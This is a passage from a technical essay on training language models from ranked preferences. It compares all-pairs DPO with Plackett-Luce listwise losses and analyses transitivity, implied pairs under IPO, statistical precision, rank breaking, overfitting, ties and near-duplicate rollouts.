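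Liu and colleagues direct their criticism at all-pairs DPO, but it loses no transitive comparisons, because its pairs already include every comparison the ranking implies. GraphDPO's graph has an edge from one response to another whenever the first ranks higher, so its edges are the same comparisons, 28 for a strict ranking of eight and 21 for the APPS example. In image generation, *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* similarly credits a Plackett-Luce loss with enforcing consistency across the whole ranking by encouraging each image to be preferred to all lower-ranked ones. All-pairs DPO also encourages each response to be preferred to all lower-ranked ones. Any advantage these methods have over it must therefore come from how their losses combine the comparisons.

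### What the loss leaves out

The all-pairs loss for a prompt is the sum of $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ over its pairs, which is the negative logarithm of a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities. Using a product treats the pairs as if a grader had judged each one separately. Separate judgments can contradict one another, so this model assigns some probability to cycles, which a grader who ranks a list cannot produce.

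The pairwise loss discards transitivity in the sense that it leaves some probability on cycles, whereas the Plackett-Luce model assigns all of its probability to rankings. With three equally good responses, cycles take up a quarter of the probability under the pairwise loss, as in the earlier coin-toss example. The share rises to 62.5 per cent for four responses and 99.98 per cent for eight. In the earlier example with scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, the Plackett-Luce model gave the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.28, while multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.25.

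The practical effect is smaller than these percentages suggest, because training uses the loss to estimate scores, not the model to predict cycles. The Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models assign the same probability to each pairwise comparison. If a grader's rankings follow Plackett-Luce, the expected all-pairs loss is therefore lowest when the margins equal the true differences in reward. Pairwise training does change how precisely a limited number of rankings determines those margins, and how much confidence the pairs appear to justify.

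Ignoring that the pairs come from the same ranking does more harm when the developer selects pairs after seeing that ranking. Suppose a noisy grader ranks the same three responses many times, following a Plackett-Luce model with rewards of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The table shows the margins that minimize the expected DPO loss for each pair-selection scheme.

| Scheme | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
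| All pairs, best versus rest, or one random pair | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Best versus worst | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| Adjacent pairs | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Best-versus-worst selection overstates the difference between A and C by half. It includes the pair A–C only when B finishes between them, and the ranking A, B, C is 3.3 times as likely as C, B, A. Over all rankings, A finishes above C only 2.2 times as often as C finishes above A. Adjacent pairs understate the difference by about a quarter, because neighbours in a ranking are more likely to be responses the grader found hard to separate.

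Both schemes still put the responses in the right order. The calculation is idealized, since developers usually rank each group once, often with a reward model that returns the same scores every time, and the choice of β and the length of training also affect the margins. But the calculation shows that the pairwise loss can recover the correct margins without a record of the original ranking, as long as the selection of pairs does not distort the results.

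### How adding implied pairs can change the solution

If a dataset already contains the pairs A–B and B–C, including A–C adds no new information about the order. Whether it changes the trained model depends on whether the loss has a target for the size of each margin.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, has a fixed target. Its loss for a pair is $(m-c)^2$, where $m$ is the margin and $c$ is a constant. Training on A–B and B–C alone can reach a loss of zero by setting both margins to $c$, which puts A ahead of C by $2c$. Adding the implied pair A–C introduces a penalty, because the target for that pair is also $c$. By symmetry, the margins A–B and B–C stay equal. Calling each of them $u$, the total loss is

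$$2(u-c)^2+(2u-c)^2,$$

which is lowest at $u=2c/3$. The margin between A and C shrinks from $2c$ to $4c/3$.

DPO behaves similarly with *label smoothing*, which treats each label as having a fixed chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10 per cent, the loss for a pair is $-0.9\log\sigma(m)-0.1\log\sigma(-m)$. It is lowest when $\sigma(m)=0.9$, which gives a margin of $m=\log 9\approx2.20$. With all three pairs, the minimum satisfies $\sigma(u)+\sigma(2u)=1.8$, which gives $u\approx1.63$.

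| Loss | Training pairs | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO with target c | A–B, B–C | c | c | 2c |
| IPO with target c | All three | 2c/3 | 2c/3 | 4c/3 |
| DPO, 10% label smoothing | A–B, B–C | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| DPO, 10% label smoothing | All three | 1.63 | 1.63 | 3.27 |
| Plain DPO | Either set | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

The conflict arises because these losses apply the same target to close and distant pairs. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C almost 99 per cent of the time. Label smoothing sets the target for A–C at 90 per cent too, so no set of scores can meet all three targets.

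Plain DPO has no such conflict. Its loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so raising all the margins together always improves the fit to a consistent ranking. This leaves no finite solution, which causes problems that a later section covers. Early in training, adding the implied pair A–C drives the best and worst responses apart faster, the opposite of its effect in IPO. The chain alone gives A, B and C net pushes of +1, 0 and −1, in units of β/2, and adding A–C makes them +2, 0 and −2.

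Fisch, Zayats and colleagues proved the IPO result for any number of responses in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). With K responses, moving from the chain to its transitive closure reduces each adjacent margin from $c$ to $2c/K$ and the gap between the best and worst responses from $(K-1)c$ to $2(K-1)c/K$. With eight responses, each adjacent margin falls to a quarter of the target and the total gap falls from $7c$ to $1.75c$. Fisch and colleagues consider this perverse because seeing A beat C directly should increase confidence that A is better.

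The effect does not change the order of the scores. If every prompt has the same number of ranked responses, a developer can also undo it by multiplying $c$ by K/2. If the number varies, this correction fails because no single target suits all prompts.

Fisch and colleagues compared IPO with *pessimistic DPO*, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty gives DPO a finite solution, which for a single pair is a constant margin, as in IPO. They tested both losses with and without the implied comparison on a toy problem with three possible responses, optimizing the response probabilities directly. Adding the comparison compressed the probabilities under IPO but made no visible difference under pessimistic DPO, across four values of β and six strengths of the penalty.

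Fisch and colleagues attribute the difference to IPO's penalty growing with the square of the distance from the target, while pessimistic DPO's grows more slowly. That can only be part of the explanation, because the label-smoothed loss also grows less than quadratically, and adding the implied pair still shrank its adjacent margins by a quarter. They also plotted probabilities, which may hide changes in the margins when the best response already has most of the probability. Their experiment shows that a finite target does not necessarily make the model sensitive to implied pairs, but it used no language model and at most three responses.

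Their main proposal, *reward model distillation*, avoids the conflict. It trains the margin between two responses to match the difference between their rewards under a separate reward model. The reward difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. A set of scores that matches the chain therefore matches the closure too, and adding implied pairs leaves the solution unchanged. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a distilled model won 65.6 per cent of comparisons with its starting model, and a DPO model won 64.2 per cent. That experiment used ordinary pairs, so it does not test the advantage on rankings. The approach also needs a numerical reward for each response, which a human ranking does not provide.

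### Whether trained models rank responses correctly

A model whose preferences are transitive can still rank responses in the wrong order. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens using *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. They used the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ rather than the DPO score because developers sample responses from the model's probabilities.

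The table shows results, in percentages, for four public models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The second column adjusts for length because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. The ideal is the accuracy a model would reach if it optimized its training objective perfectly on the true preferences. The table gives the median ideal over a range of β.

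| Model | Accuracy | Length-adjusted accuracy | Ideal | Length-adjusted ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 54 | 99 | 98 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 53 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40 | 54 | 93 | 73 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 53 | 99 | 97 |

Even after the adjustment for length, the models did barely better than chance. DPO also seems to have made little difference. On AlpacaFarm, Tülu 2's length-adjusted accuracy was 53.2 per cent before DPO and 53.4 per cent after it.

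The models did even worse at ranking whole sets of responses. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues counted a success only if the model's probabilities put all four in the right order. The 14 models they tested succeeded between 1.2 and 3.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the length adjustment, while a random ordering would match a strict ranking 4.2 per cent of the time. Zephyr's length-adjusted figure rose from 2.7 to 3.5 per cent with DPO. These were existing public models, so the result does not show how well a model would do if trained with all-pairs DPO on complete rankings.

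To see what happens during training, they ran DPO on Anthropic's human preference data with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each. The loss fell steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum.

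Let $c$ now stand for the reference policy's log-probability of the loser minus that of the winner. The trained model gives the winner a higher probability only when the margin exceeds $\beta c$, so the loss on the pair must fall below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the numerical example from the first section, $c$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the margin must exceed 1 and the loss must fall below 0.31. The example's margin is 0.8 and its loss is 0.37, so the model still gives the loser a higher probability. If $c$ were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

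In some cases, even perfect optimization leaves the loser more probable. If a share $\alpha$ of graders prefers the winner, the ideal model satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the same example, the winner becomes more likely than the loser only if more than 73 per cent of graders prefer it. This follows from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, so low ranking accuracy is not in itself evidence that DPO has failed to learn the preferences. The size of the gap between actual and ideal accuracy is better evidence that training stops well short of its theoretical solution. The ideal figures are somewhat uncertain because they rely on vote shares from a limited number of people and treat unanimous votes as nearly certain preferences.

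Because probabilities also depend on the reference policy, adding implied pairs can reverse a ranking by probability while leaving the order of the scores intact. Suppose an IPO run targets a log-ratio difference of 5, and the reference policy favours C over B by 4 in log-probability. Training on the chain A–B, B–C makes B more probable than C, since −4 + 5 is positive. Adding A–C reduces the trained difference between B and C to 3.33, so C remains more probable.

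Ranking accuracy can rise while a model's responses get worse. In a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, Chen, Malladi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's responses at different stages of training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference policy, but later accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A model can learn to classify the responses in a dataset without producing better ones, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

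Measuring accuracy by the DPO score would test more directly whether the model has learned the preferences. Fisch and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found separately trained reward models were more accurate than this score and generalized better. This points to a weakness in what DPO learns, but the weakness can be detected with ordinary pairwise data, whether or not the pairs come from rankings.

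In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) attribute the problem partly to the Bradley-Terry model, arguing that it cannot guarantee an accurate ranking of several responses. They train instead on a smooth approximation of *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research that gives more weight to the top of the list. In their experiments, NDCG-based losses raised ranking accuracy more than Bradley-Terry losses did.

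The argument about guarantees does not distinguish pairwise from listwise losses. If a prompt's total all-pairs loss is below log 2, the loss on every pair is too, so every pair is in the right order. If its Plackett-Luce loss is below log 2, each response in turn has more than half of the probability among those that remain, so the order is again correct. Above that threshold, either loss can leave errors in the ranking. The case for NDCG therefore rests on its measured gain in accuracy, which could come from its emphasis on the top of the list rather than from transitivity.

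## When pairs repeat the same information

All-pairs DPO uses each part of a ranking several times, which is the redundancy Liu and colleagues criticize. When a noisy grader ranks the responses and the trainer handles each prompt's pairs together, this redundancy reduces precision only slightly. It does more harm when the trainer scatters the pairs across a dataset or when several rollouts are nearly identical.

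### Seven margins, 28 terms

DPO's loss depends only on differences between scores, so K responses to a prompt give K−1 independent differences. With eight responses, the all-pairs loss has 28 terms, but the seven differences between neighbours in the ranking can be added to get the other 21. In general, (K−1)(K−2)/2 terms use differences that can be calculated this way, which is 3 terms for K = 4 and 105 for K = 16.

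The surplus terms add nothing to the order, but they do change the gradient, as in the earlier comparison of first training steps.

### Why one ranking is not 28 observations

The Plackett-Luce model has an equivalent description that shows how the pairs depend on each other. The grader adds an independent random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the true reward of each response and ranks the responses by the totals. Each response keeps the same error in every comparison, so a large positive error for A helps it in all seven of its comparisons.

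Suppose A, B and C are equally good. A has a one-in-three chance of coming first, so it beats both B and C a third of the time. If the two results were independent, A would win both only a quarter of the time, because it beats each of them half the time. And once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, A is certain to beat C.

A *composite likelihood* multiplies the probabilities of overlapping pieces of data as if the pieces were independent. The all-pairs loss is the negative logarithm of a composite likelihood whose pieces are pairs. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) calls the same construction a quasi-likelihood and shows that it can still recover the true rewards, provided the comparisons connect the items well enough.

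Each pair, taken alone, still has the correct probability, so the expected gradient of the summed loss is zero at the true rewards whether or not the pairs are independent. Dependence affects the precision of the estimate instead. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, give the variance for a large number $n$ of rankings as

$$\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}J\,H^{-1},$$

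where $H$ is the expected curvature of the composite loss for one ranking and $J$ is the variance of its gradient. If the pairs really were independent, $J$ would equal $H$ and the variance would be $H^{-1}/n$.

When all responses have equal rewards, the gradient for a response depends only on how many comparisons it wins. In a random ranking of eight responses, the number of wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, so its variance is 5.25. If the seven comparisons were independent coin tosses, the variance would be 1.75. Because the ranking triples the variance, its 28 pairs are equivalent to about 9.3 (28/3) independent comparisons. For K responses, the variance is (K+1)/3 times what it would be with independent comparisons.

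A loss that uses the full Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking does slightly better. When the rewards are equal, it gives as much information as $2(K-1-\tfrac12-\tfrac13-\dots-\tfrac1K)$ independent comparisons.

| K | Pairs | Independent comparisons, all-pairs loss | Independent comparisons, full ranking loss | Extra variance of the all-pairs loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
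| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 8 | 28 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 13% |
| 16 | 120 | 21.2 | 25.2 | 19% |

With eight responses, a developer using the all-pairs loss would need about 13 per cent more rankings to reach the same precision. The extra requirement approaches one third as K grows. These figures apply only when the rewards are equal. The all-pairs loss still uses most of the information in a ranking, although counting 28 pairs as 28 observations greatly exaggerates the evidence.

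### Splitting a ranking still recovers the reward

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two losses for training reward models. It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a network.

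Their first result is that both methods converge to the true reward. For all pairs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}n}},$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The $n$ here counts rankings, not pairs. The bound for the full ranking loss shrinks with $n$ at the same rate but has an extra factor of K², which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof.

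The second result is that, in large samples, both estimates follow a normal distribution around the true value. The variance of the full-ranking estimate is the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the lower limit for regular estimators. The all-pairs estimate maximizes a composite likelihood, and its variance is larger. Splitting the ranking into pairs therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it in large samples.

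Zhu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three random features, rankings of K = 4 or K = 9 responses, and between 10 and 500 samples. The errors of both losses fell as the sample grew. The full ranking loss had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9. The calculation for equal rewards is consistent with this, with extra variance of 6 per cent at K = 4 and 14 per cent at K = 9.

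A more precise reward estimate does not guarantee a better model. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons are available. This happens because the data barely cover some responses, and using rankings instead of pairs does not fix that.

The full ranking (Plackett-Luce) loss also relies on a stronger assumption than the all-pairs loss. The all-pairs loss assumes only that each pairwise result follows the Bradley-Terry model, while the Plackett-Luce loss assumes that the grader chooses from the top down. A grader might instead eliminate the worst response first, with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, then the next worst, and so on. Every pair still follows Bradley-Terry with the same rewards, so the all-pairs loss recovers them.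 For this grader, with rewards of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, the Plackett-Luce loss would understate the margin between the best and worst responses by about 7 per cent, even with unlimited data.

### Which pairs give the right answer

Statisticians call the conversion of rankings into pairs *rank breaking*. A rank-breaking scheme is *consistent* if the estimated rewards converge to the true ones as the number of rankings grows. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed in 2013 that, for complete Plackett-Luce rankings, a consistent scheme that compares the response in a given position with any lower-ranked response must compare it with all lower-ranked responses and weight those comparisons equally (reported in Khetan and Oh, 2016, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*).

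All-pairs and best-versus-rest training satisfy this rule. Adjacent pairs violate it because they compare the first response with the second but not with the third, and best-versus-worst training violates it too. Zhao and Xia proved that the rule is both necessary and sufficient for composite likelihoods of this kind.

For example, suppose three responses A, B and C are ranked, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the exponentials of their rewards. Under best-versus-rest training, the pair A–B appears when A or B comes first. A comes first with probability $a/(a+b+c)$ and B with probability $b/(a+b+c)$, so A wins the pair with odds of $a$ to $b$, as Bradley-Terry requires.

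Now keep only the pair formed by first and second place. The odds that A is first and B second, against B first and A second, are

$$\frac{a}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{b}{b+c}\;:\;\frac{b}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{a}{a+c}\;=\;(a+c):(b+c).$$

The comparison between A and B now depends on the reward of C. With rewards of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, the correct odds are 1.49 to 1, but this pair gives 1.29 to 1. More rankings would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. The same dependence is why adjacent pairs understated the margins in the earlier example.

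Best-versus-rest training depends more on the Plackett-Luce assumption than all-pairs training does. Zhao and Xia also studied normal errors in place of Gumbel errors. In that case, the only consistent scheme gives every pair of positions equal weight, and the loss must use the pairwise probabilities that normal errors imply.

A developer can recover most of the precision that all-pairs training loses by reweighting the pairs. Khetan and Oh weight each pair by $1/(K-p)$, where $p$ is the winner's rank out of K and $K-p$ is the number of responses ranked below it. With equal weights at K = 8, the first-placed response wins seven of the 28 pairs and the seventh-placed response wins one. In simulations with 1,024 items, where each ranking gave the top places among 128 of them, the weighted pairs matched the accuracy of the full likelihood, and equally weighted pairs did worse. Zhao and Xia found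 that Khetan and Oh's method was faster but less precise than an approximation to the full-likelihood fit on complete rankings of ten items with widely spread rewards.

With a slightly different weight, $1/(K-p+1)$, the gradient of the weighted all-pairs loss is exactly half the gradient of the Plackett-Luce loss at the start of DPO training, when all scores are zero. If the true rewards are equal, the two losses also have the same precision. Pairwise and listwise training therefore differ partly in how much weight each pair receives.

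Ties weaken these guarantees. Khetan and Oh assume that tied responses have an order that the grades don't show, so a response can serve as the winner only if it is known to rank above or below every other response. In the earlier APPS example, every program is tied with at least one other, so no set of pairs from that group satisfies the condition.

### Graders that never change their minds

A fixed reward model gives the same eight responses the same scores every time, and a verifier normally does too. Neither samples rankings from a Plackett-Luce model, because scoring the responses again would produce the same ranking.

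For such a grader there is no finite reward to recover from one prompt. Zhao and Xia proved that the composite estimate is finite only if every response can reach every other through a chain of wins. However many times the grader repeats a single ranking, no chain of wins leads from the last response to the first. The margins then have no finite target under either loss, so comparing the large-sample variances of the two losses is not directly meaningful.

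The bias of adjacent pairs also disappears, because it came from random errors changing which responses were neighbours. If the grader always ranks A, B, C, the chain always contains A–B and B–C and gives the correct order. Adjacent pairs are then statistically consistent, but in practice they still start slowly and leave long-range errors uncorrected, as described earlier.

The pairs are still dependent. When a reward model overrates one response, that single error affects every pair containing it. If the model ranks the worst of eight responses first, seven of the 28 labels are wrong, all in favour of that response. Someone who treats the pairs as separate observations would count this one error as seven independent pieces of evidence.

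Across many prompts, a language model may be trained on similar comparisons with opposite outcomes, so a finite solution can exist even though the grader is deterministic. The differences that the model can't account for then act like noise. This noise may not follow the Plackett-Luce model, so the theorems are only a rough guide to how much splitting rankings hurts.

### Overfitting from scattered pairs

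Redundant pairs can make a reward model overfit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that InstructGPT's labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, and that the comparisons from each labelling task were highly correlated. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over the shuffled pairs may update the model on the same text eight times, at different points in the pass. The developers fixed this by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into a single batch element, so that the model updated on the whole ranking at once. They kept every pair, which suggests that the repeated updates, rather than the redundant terms in the loss, caused the overfitting.

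Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, dropped pairs instead. They asked each scientist to rate five AI-generated hypotheses, based on the scientist's own paper, for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They then trained a reward model from the language model Qwen3-14B on pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. When the training data included pairs whose order already followed from other pairs by transitivity, accuracy was nearly 90 per cent on the training pairs but below 60 per cent on the test pairs. They therefore kept only four consecutive pairs out of the ten possible for each scientist.

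It is less clear how much dropping the pairs improved the final model. In a comparison of base models with fixed training settings, Qwen3-14B peaked at about 61.5 per cent test accuracy on the reduced data. If the earlier run used similar settings, removing the pairs mainly lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy only slightly. The final biology model, which Bao and colleagues tuned separately, reached 69 per cent accuracy on novelty, 62 on feasibility and 67 on probability.

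Some of the dropped pairs may also have contained new information. The same four pairs served all three criteria, but a scientist can rank hypotheses differently on each criterion. If the first and third hypotheses both beat the second on feasibility, those two results don't show whether the first or the third is more feasible.

Both cases involved reward models, which learn a separate score for each text. DPO's loss has the same form, with the model's own log-ratio as the score, so the same overfitting is plausible when a trainer shuffles pairs from large groups. A developer can test for it by comparing training on shuffled pairs with training on grouped pairs before discarding any pairs.

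### Computation that a trainer can avoid

Grouping the pairs also means that a trainer need not process 56 responses for a prompt that has only eight. The total gradient of the all-pairs loss for one prompt, with the responses numbered from best to worst, is

$$-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad
c_i=\sum_{j>i}\sigma(s_j-s_i)-\sum_{j<i}\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

The trainer can compute the eight scores, combine them into eight coefficients $c_i$, and calculate one weighted gradient per response. The 28 logistic terms require only simple arithmetic on the eight scores. The reference policy is frozen, so the trainer can compute its eight log-probabilities once and reuse them throughout training.

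If the eight responses are too long to hold in memory together, the trainer can first compute the scores without keeping the intermediate results, then process the responses again one at a time with the coefficients fixed. This takes 16 forward passes through the trained model instead of 56, and gives the same gradient.

A trainer can reuse the probabilities only if all the pairs from a prompt belong to the same update. If it spreads them across updates, the model changes in between and the trainer has to recompute the probabilities. A fair comparison between all-pairs and listwise losses should therefore group each prompt's pairs into one update. Otherwise the listwise loss will appear to need less compute because of how the trainer is written.

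### Prompts with more pairs weigh more

If the trainer adds up the loss on all pairs, prompts with more responses have more influence. In InstructGPT's data, the longest rankings yielded six times as many pairs as the shortest. The usual correction, described by Lambert, is to average the loss over the pairs within each prompt.

The imbalance also arises when every prompt has the same number of rollouts, because two rollouts with the same score don't form a pair. With eight rollouts and a pass-or-fail verifier, a problem with $m$ correct answers gives $m(8-m)$ pairs. One correct answer gives 7 pairs, and four give 16. If every pair counts equally, problems the model solves half the time get more than twice the weight of those it solves once in eight attempts. A developer may want that emphasis, but should choose it deliberately.

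Averaging instead gives a ranking of nine no more total weight than a ranking of four, even though the longer ranking contains more information. When the rewards are equal, nine responses are equivalent to 10.8 independent comparisons under the all-pairs loss and four are equivalent to 3.6, so their total weights should have a ratio of three to one. Adding the pair losses gives six to one, and averaging them gives one to one. Dividing each prompt's summed loss by K+1 gives the correct ratio.

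Summing the loss over pairs also makes extraction schemes harder to compare when they produce different numbers of pairs, as in the earlier test of the star and the chain against a single pair. Averaging within each prompt corrects for the number of pairs, but the size of the gradient still depends on which pairs the scheme selects.

### Near-identical rollouts

Sampling several responses from one model often produces near-copies, such as solutions that make the same mistake in slightly different words. Each copy adds K−1 pairs to its group. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method for estimating rewards, maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust to such copies, or approximate clones.

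The effect is easy to see when graders disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of graders rank three responses A, B, C, and 30 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. B beats A 30 per cent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 65 per cent. When every pair has equal weight, the fit makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, so the fitted scores follow the order of the average win rates and A scores highest.

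Suppose we add a near-copy of C, which graders rank next to the original. A's average stays at 70 per cent, but B's rises to 77 per cent because B now beats two weak responses every time. B now has the highest average, even though 70 per cent of graders still prefer A to B.

The reversal can happen only when no single set of rewards describes the preferences. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model and there were no penalty, more data would lead to the right rewards with or without the clone. Real preference data seldom follow that model, and stopping DPO early can limit the scores much as a penalty does.

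*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes a weighted likelihood that gives similar responses less weight, and proves that the resulting estimator is robust to approximate clones. In an experiment with neural networks, clones changed the standard method's output significantly more than the weighted method's.

For rollouts from the model under training, giving duplicates less weight doesn't always help. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and five of the six incorrect ones make the same error. Ten of the 12 pairs then contain that error, so the loss puts five times as much weight on it as on the other one. But the model also makes the common error more often, and the RLHF objective averages reward over the model's own responses, so the extra weight is consistent with that objective. The case for removing duplicates is stronger when they come from the way a dataset was assembled, such as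 from several models trained on the same source, because their number is then a poor guide to what the trained model will produce.

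## When comparisons conflict

The pairs taken from a strict ranking are logically consistent, because any scores that fall from the first response to the last satisfy every pair. Liu and colleagues' objection that splitting a ranking produces conflicting supervision therefore doesn't hold in the logical sense for strict rankings. The grader can still cause problems. Forcing tied responses into an order adds constraints with no basis in quality, and judging each pair separately can produce cycles that no scores satisfy.

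### A middle response both wins and loses

Number the responses to a prompt from 1 (best) to K (worst). In the all-pairs loss, response $i$ wins $K-i$ pairs and loses $i-1$. When all scores are equal, every pair pulls on its two scores with the same weight, one half, so the gradient for response $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=\frac{i-1}{2}-\frac{K-i}{2}=\frac{2i-K-1}{2}.$$

For K = 4, the gradients for A, B, C and D are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, where a negative gradient means the score rises. The B–C and B–D comparisons push B's score up, and the A–B comparison pushes it down.

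The pairs are consistent with each other, even though they pull B in opposite directions. If the scores can move freely, a step of size $\eta$ on the summed loss widens the margin between responses $i$ and $j$ by $\eta(j-i)$, so all six margins grow at once.

The pulls cancel only if the trainer sums them. If it instead shuffles the pairs and updates on one at a time, a randomly drawn pair containing B pulls B up by 0.5 with probability two thirds and down by 0.5 with probability one third. The average pull is 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.47. For the fourth of eight responses, the average is only 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The top response has no noise at the start, because every pair pulls it up. A small learning rate lets the noise average out over a pass through the data, and grouping each prompt's pairs into one update removes the noise.

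### Forcing an order on ties

In the earlier example, where a verifier marks 3 of 8 rollouts correct, 3 of the 13 tied pairs are between correct answers and 10 are between wrong ones. A developer who insists on a strict ranking must choose arbitrarily among the 720 that put every correct answer above every wrong one. The table shows the resulting push on each score at the first step, where a positive number means the score rises.

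| Response | Ties left out | Ties forced into an order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, placed 1st | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Correct, placed 2nd | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Correct, placed 3rd | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, placed 4th | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, placed 5th | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, placed 6th | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, placed 7th | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Wrong, placed 8th | −1.5 | −3.5 |

Forcing an order on tied answers makes training initially raise the score of a wrong answer, because that answer wins four made-up comparisons and loses three real ones. The average push within each group is unchanged, so breaking ties at random mostly adds noise. Breaking them by a visible property, such as length, is worse because the model can learn to produce that property.

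Language-model judges often break ties in this way. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested judges on responses that followed all the formatting instructions in a prompt and so were equal on the criterion the judge was told to apply. When comparing two such responses, four open models declared a tie in only 2.4 to 7.3 per cent of cases, although the judging prompt offered that option. When the same models scored the responses separately, they gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs. The pairwise verdicts tended to favour responses rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, so training on them would teach a model those styles.

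In September 2024, Chen and colleagues examined how such pairs affect DPO. If graders split evenly on a pair, the ideal margin is zero, so the trained model should keep the reference policy's probability ratio between the two responses. Plain DPO uses only a winner and a loser, so it keeps widening the margin. Chen and colleagues' near-tied translations, described earlier, entered training this way, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner.

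They found a similar loss of quality in summarization. The dataset had no scores to identify ties, so they first trained a DPO model and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied. Removing these pairs, about 15 per cent of the total, improved the summaries. In both tasks, keeping the ties also held the model closer to the reference policy. The effect was stronger in translation, where half the pairs were ties.

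Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that assign a probability to ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a grader notices a difference only above some threshold $\alpha$. For a margin $d$,

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Both models are set so that equal responses tie half the time, which gives $\alpha=\log 3\approx1.10$.

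Both losses pull the margin of a tied pair back toward zero. At a margin of 1, the pull has a weight of 0.37β under Rao-Kupper and 0.12β under Davidson, while plain DPO would push the responses further apart with a weight of 0.27β. Adding labelled ties lowered quality with plain DPO but not with either of these losses.

The choice to use a tie-aware loss for a verifier's ties should depend on whether the tied solutions are equally good. Two solutions with the same correct answer may differ in clarity, and one may have reached the answer by luck. Leaving the pair out of training, as GraphDPO also does, lets the model favor one over the other, whereas a tie-aware loss pushes their implicit rewards toward the same value.

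Some ties also come from how a developer reads the judge's output. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked judges to rate responses from 1 to 9. Taking only the most probable mark produced ties on 17 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o and 35 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. They also averaged all nine marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. On the tied pairs, this average favoured the benchmark's preferred response 72 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 69 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. A developer can therefore partly recover an order from these ties, unlike from a binary verifier's ties.

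### What a cycle does to the loss

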